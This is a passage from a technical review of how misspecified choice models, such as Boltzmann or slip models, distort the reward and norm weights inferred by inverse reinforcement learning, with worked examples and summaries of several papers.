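With β = 5, the gap w₂ − w₁ is 0.73, and weights that sum to one are 0.13 and 0.87. An agent that planned with these weights would break norm 2 for one step to avoid breaking norm 1 for seven. At a given β, the gap depends only on how often the demonstrator slips, so it would be the same whether the demonstrator considered norm 2 ten times or a million times as serious as norm 1. With β = 150, the gap shrinks to 0.024. If the demonstrator considers the norms almost equally serious, the fit at β = 5 instead exaggerates the difference.

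Adding a third, still graver norm makes the model strictly misspecified. Suppose the demonstrator faces each pair of norms equally often and slips as before. To match this behavior, a Boltzmann model would need equal gaps between norms 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, which is impossible because the first two gaps add up to the third. The table shows the best fits with β = 15.

| | Demonstrator | Observed-to-model fit | Model-to-observed fit |
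|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks norm 2 to spare norm 1 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Breaks norm 3 to spare norm 2 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Breaks norm 3 to spare norm 1 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Weights | any in this order | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.10, 0.33, 0.57 |

The two directions of relative entropy now give different weights, and we can infer little from either set about the demonstrator's own weights, which could be 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The observed-to-model divergence is only 0.016 per choice, so an observer could easily mistake this for a good fit.

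### When the fitted rewards still rank actions correctly

In these examples the fit ranks the norms correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* determines when an observer can rely on this. The analysis assumes unlimited data, a reward that can take any value for each transition, and an algorithm that finds a reward function under which its model reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly. It examines whether that reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

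- An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often.
- The same observer recovers the full ranking only if the demonstrator really follows a Boltzmann policy, though the observer may have the wrong β.
- An observer who assumes a soft-optimal policy recovers the full ranking only if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, again with any weight on the entropy bonus.
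- An observer who assumes an optimal policy has no guarantee under any departure from that assumption.

The demonstrator who slips at random meets the first condition, so a Boltzmann fit with unrestricted rewards would identify the right optimal policies, but only for the environment in which the observer recorded the behaviour. Suppose the delivery driver's weights are 0.2 for blocking the cycle lane and 0.8 for delivering late, and the driver chooses at random on 5% of deliveries. The record covers ordinary streets, where the driver prefers to stop in the lane, and streets where stopping blocks it for 20 times as long, where the driver prefers to park further away. A Boltzmann model fits both kinds of street exactly with βw₁ = 0.386 and βw₂ = 4.05, which makes the fitted ratio w₂/w₁ 10.5, whereas the true ratio is 4. On a street where stopping blocks the lane for five times as long, the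 model predicts that the driver will stop there 89% of the time, but the driver would do so only 2.5% of the time.

The tolerance for a wrong β may also fail if the weights must sum to one, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm.

### How large the errors can be

Checking only whether a reward function ranks policies correctly counts a slight error and a complete reversal equally as failures. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between reward functions. They remove differences that never affect the ranking, such as potential shaping, rescale each reward function to length one, and take half the distance between the two. The measure runs from 0, when the rankings agree, to 1, when one reward function is effectively the negative of the other.

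By this measure, no model whose policy varies continuously with the rewards, including Boltzmann and soft-optimal models, guarantees that a small change in the observed policy causes only a small change in the inferred rewards. A driver with β = 2 and w₁ = 0.499 stops in the cycle lane on 50.1% of deliveries, and one with w₁ = 0.501 stops there on 49.9%. The relative entropy between their policies is 0.000008, but the distance between their rewards is 1 because they rank the two actions in opposite orders.

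The result may matter less than it seems to. Both drivers in the example are almost indifferent, so mistaking one for the other would do either very little harm. Rescaling to length one hides how weak their preferences are. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that others may allow weaker guarantees.

A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment's transitions causes more trouble. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in either can leave a reward distance of 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.90 chooses between a reward of 90 now and 100.1 at the next step. The delayed reward is worth 90.09 now, so the demonstrator slightly prefers to wait. An observer who knows the delayed reward but assumes γ = 0.91 infers an immediate reward of about 91. An agent that planned with this inferred reward and the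 correct γ would take the immediate reward instead. The error of 0.01 in γ matters so much because two large amounts nearly cancel. With rewards of about 1, the same error would change the inferred reward by only about 0.01.

The proofs rely on reward functions in which such cancellations occur, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results. A short list of norms with bounded weights is one such restriction, but it helps only if the list can express what the demonstrator cares about.

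Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the demonstrator model by D(true policy‖assumed policy), computing both policies from the same weights, and ask how far the maximum likelihood weights can be from the true ones.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to continuous actions. For any record, any assumed model and any positive tolerance, they construct a demonstrator whose divergence from the model stays below the tolerance in every state and for all weights. Each recorded action is the one this demonstrator is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrator has extremely narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice,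 since actions almost identical to the recorded ones would be far less probable.

Their positive result assumes that a single set of weights fits best and that the log probability of every action curves downwards in the weights at a rate of at least c. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D(true policy‖assumed policy)

where the divergence is an average over the demonstrator's states, evaluated at the true weights. With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. The divergence has curvature of at least c, so it rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance as we move away from its minimum. The true weights cannot therefore be far from the minimum unless the divergence there is large.

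That argument requires only that the assumed model have enough curvature, so it applies to the demonstrator who slips. Suppose the true gap between the two norms is 1. With β = 5, the divergence at the true weights is 0.0148 and the smallest curvature over all possible gaps is 0.166. The error in the estimated gap is therefore at most 0.42, and the actual error is 0.27. With β = 150, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's test, the smallest curvature is about 10⁻⁶¹, so the bound is useless.

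Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two common biases, a false belief about the environment and excessive impatience. These bounds can be very loose. For four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the model and 0.8 for the demonstrator, the bound for impatience is 40.

The two sets of results are compatible because they make different assumptions. If changing the weights in some direction barely affects behaviour, c is close to zero and Hong and colleagues' bound allows almost any error. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a single best-fitting reward function, that Hong and colleagues don't establish when the curvature condition holds, and that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

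Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the hopeful view, since small divergences between the assumed model and the demonstrator's policy went with small errors in the inferred reward. But each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter. In three small gridworlds, it was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated demonstrators were impatient or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. In the game Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model moved from a near-optimal policy towards one trained to imitate the players. These experiments don't test a case with a dozen norm weights, some of which could have little effect on behaviour.

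### Long tasks

Misspecification also affects how well the fitted policy imitates the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the imitation error can grow with the length of the task, even when no candidate policy assigns very small probabilities. In their example, the best candidate's trajectory distribution is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² of the demonstrator's, but maximum likelihood selects a candidate whose squared distance is proportional to ε² times the number of steps, up to a limit.

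They prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid this growth almost entirely for policies of the Boltzmann form with weights on known features of the whole history. When there are only two actions, an algorithm can reduce the growth by any constant factor in exchange for more computation.

### Biases that reveal more about rewards

A biased demonstrator can be easier to learn from than an optimal one, provided the observer knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with several known biases, including impatience, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control over random events. An observer who knew the exact bias calculated the full posterior distribution over three rewards, each with four possible values, in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. With enough data, every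 type of bias except loss aversion had some setting that led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour.

In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned three steps ahead revealed more about its reward than one who planned seven. The seven-step driver merged between two cars whatever the reward, while drivers who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if the reward gave speed enough weight. There were four possible rewards, so an observer with no evidence would have an average log loss (−log of the probability given to the true reward) of log 4, or 1.386. Watching the seven-step driver reduced this only to 1.383, while watching the three-step driver reduced it to 0.690.

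The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues modeled demonstrators with other biases as following a Boltzmann policy with β = 10, the inferences could be worse than the prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The observer concludes that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the large one.

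Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming a Boltzmann policy. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was also better than ignoring short-sightedness. All the demonstrators were simulated, so these experiments do not show that anyone can identify the right type of bias in a real person.

### Norms against rewards

The demonstrator may also follow a different kind of rule from the one the observer is trying to infer. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) examined whether an observer could learn from norm-following and reward-maximising demonstrators by inferring either norms or rewards from each. They ran experiments on the two mismatched pairs, inferring rewards from a norm follower and norms from a reward maximiser. For the matched pairs, they relied on earlier work and on the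 accepted success of inverse reinforcement learning.

In the first experiment, a care robot must give care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. The state records any current signal and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. A demonstrator followed the norm for 30 runs of 30 steps, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning program inferred a reward for each of the six states. In each of 500 trials, the resulting policy chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps.

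Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, because the state doesn't include the last signal once it has passed. However, the state does include the robot's previous action, which can serve as that memory. A robot that obeys any current signal and otherwise repeats its previous action follows the norm perfectly. The program couldn't learn this rule because it attached rewards only to states. In this environment the next state depends on the robot's action but not on the current state, so rewards for states make the same action best everywhere. Always giving care, or never giving it, would be wrong about half the time, which is consistent with the results. Rewards for combinations of states and actions could have produced the right behaviour.

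The broader argument about memory still holds. If the state had not included the previous action, even the best policy based on the state alone would have been wrong on about 40% of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past a norm will depend on. The automata in the norm-weight algorithm track the relevant history, but only for the candidate norms.

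The second experiment used a four-by-four grid in which moves went astray 20% of the time. In each of 50 trials, the demonstrator maximised random rewards attached to the cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 method, which searches for simple formulas, was then used to infer norms from the demonstrations. An agent that followed these norms often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The task may have suited norms, though, because when one cell is clearly the best, a simple formula such as "always be in this cell" can describe much of what an agent does.

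The two experiments show that each approach can be applied to the other kind of demonstrator, but not how accurate the inferred norm weights would be, because neither experiment minimised relative entropy or involved conflicting norms.

### Separating values from errors

An observer who doubts the choice model cannot infer both it and the weights from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, such as one that ignores the rewards and always produces the same policy.

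The problem remains even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, and observing the person in more environments might not solve it. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it adopts, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of behavior does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, they argue, the simplest explanations include absurd ones. One is that the person has no preferences and just follows the policy. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. A third explanation, about as simple as the true one, is that the person has the opposite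 values and always plans to defeat them.

The Boltzmann model contains a small version of this last case. Changing the sign of β and swapping w₁ and w₂ leaves β(w₂ − w₁) unchanged, so the driver's predicted behaviour and the relative entropy stay the same. An observer who requires β to be positive assumes that the driver tends to do what the driver prefers. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

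### Fitting, calibrating and bounding the error

The impossibility result applies when any planner is possible. An observer who considers only a few plausible planners can use the data to choose between them. In the example with three norms, a model that combines optimal choice with 5% random slips fits exactly, while the best Boltzmann model has a divergence of 0.016 per choice. After about 180 choices, the data would typically be 20 times as probable under the slip model. With only two norms and one kind of choice, both models fit perfectly, so no amount of data would distinguish them.

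An observer who chooses the slip model learns that this record contains information only about the order of the norms. The missing weights remain unknown, but the observer now knows to look for dilemmas in which the demonstrator's preferred action changes.

Researchers have also tried to learn more complicated biases. Hong and colleagues report that Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred rewards more accurately by also inferring people's mistaken beliefs about how their environment worked. Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried a more general approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using demonstrations from several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the bias. Chan and colleagues describe the gain over a Boltzmann model as very limited, and say that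 Shah and colleagues attributed this to the brittleness of their neural network planner.

An experimenter could also calibrate the choice model on tasks with known goals, by assigning penalties to two actions and recording how often people choose the worse one. With β = 5, a Boltzmann model predicts mistakes on 27% of choices when the penalties differ by 0.2 and on 1.8% when they differ by 0.8. The model with random slips predicts 2.5% in both cases. The observer could then use whichever model fits the results better to infer weights from norm conflicts, assuming people make the same kinds of mistakes when the stakes are moral as when an experimenter sets them.

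If neither fitting nor calibration is possible, the observer can accept some error and try to bound it. This requires a limit on how far the demonstrator's true policy could be from the model's policy at the true weights. The small divergence after fitting does not provide that limit. In the example with two norms, this divergence is zero, but the error in the gap depends on how grave the demonstrator considers norm 2.
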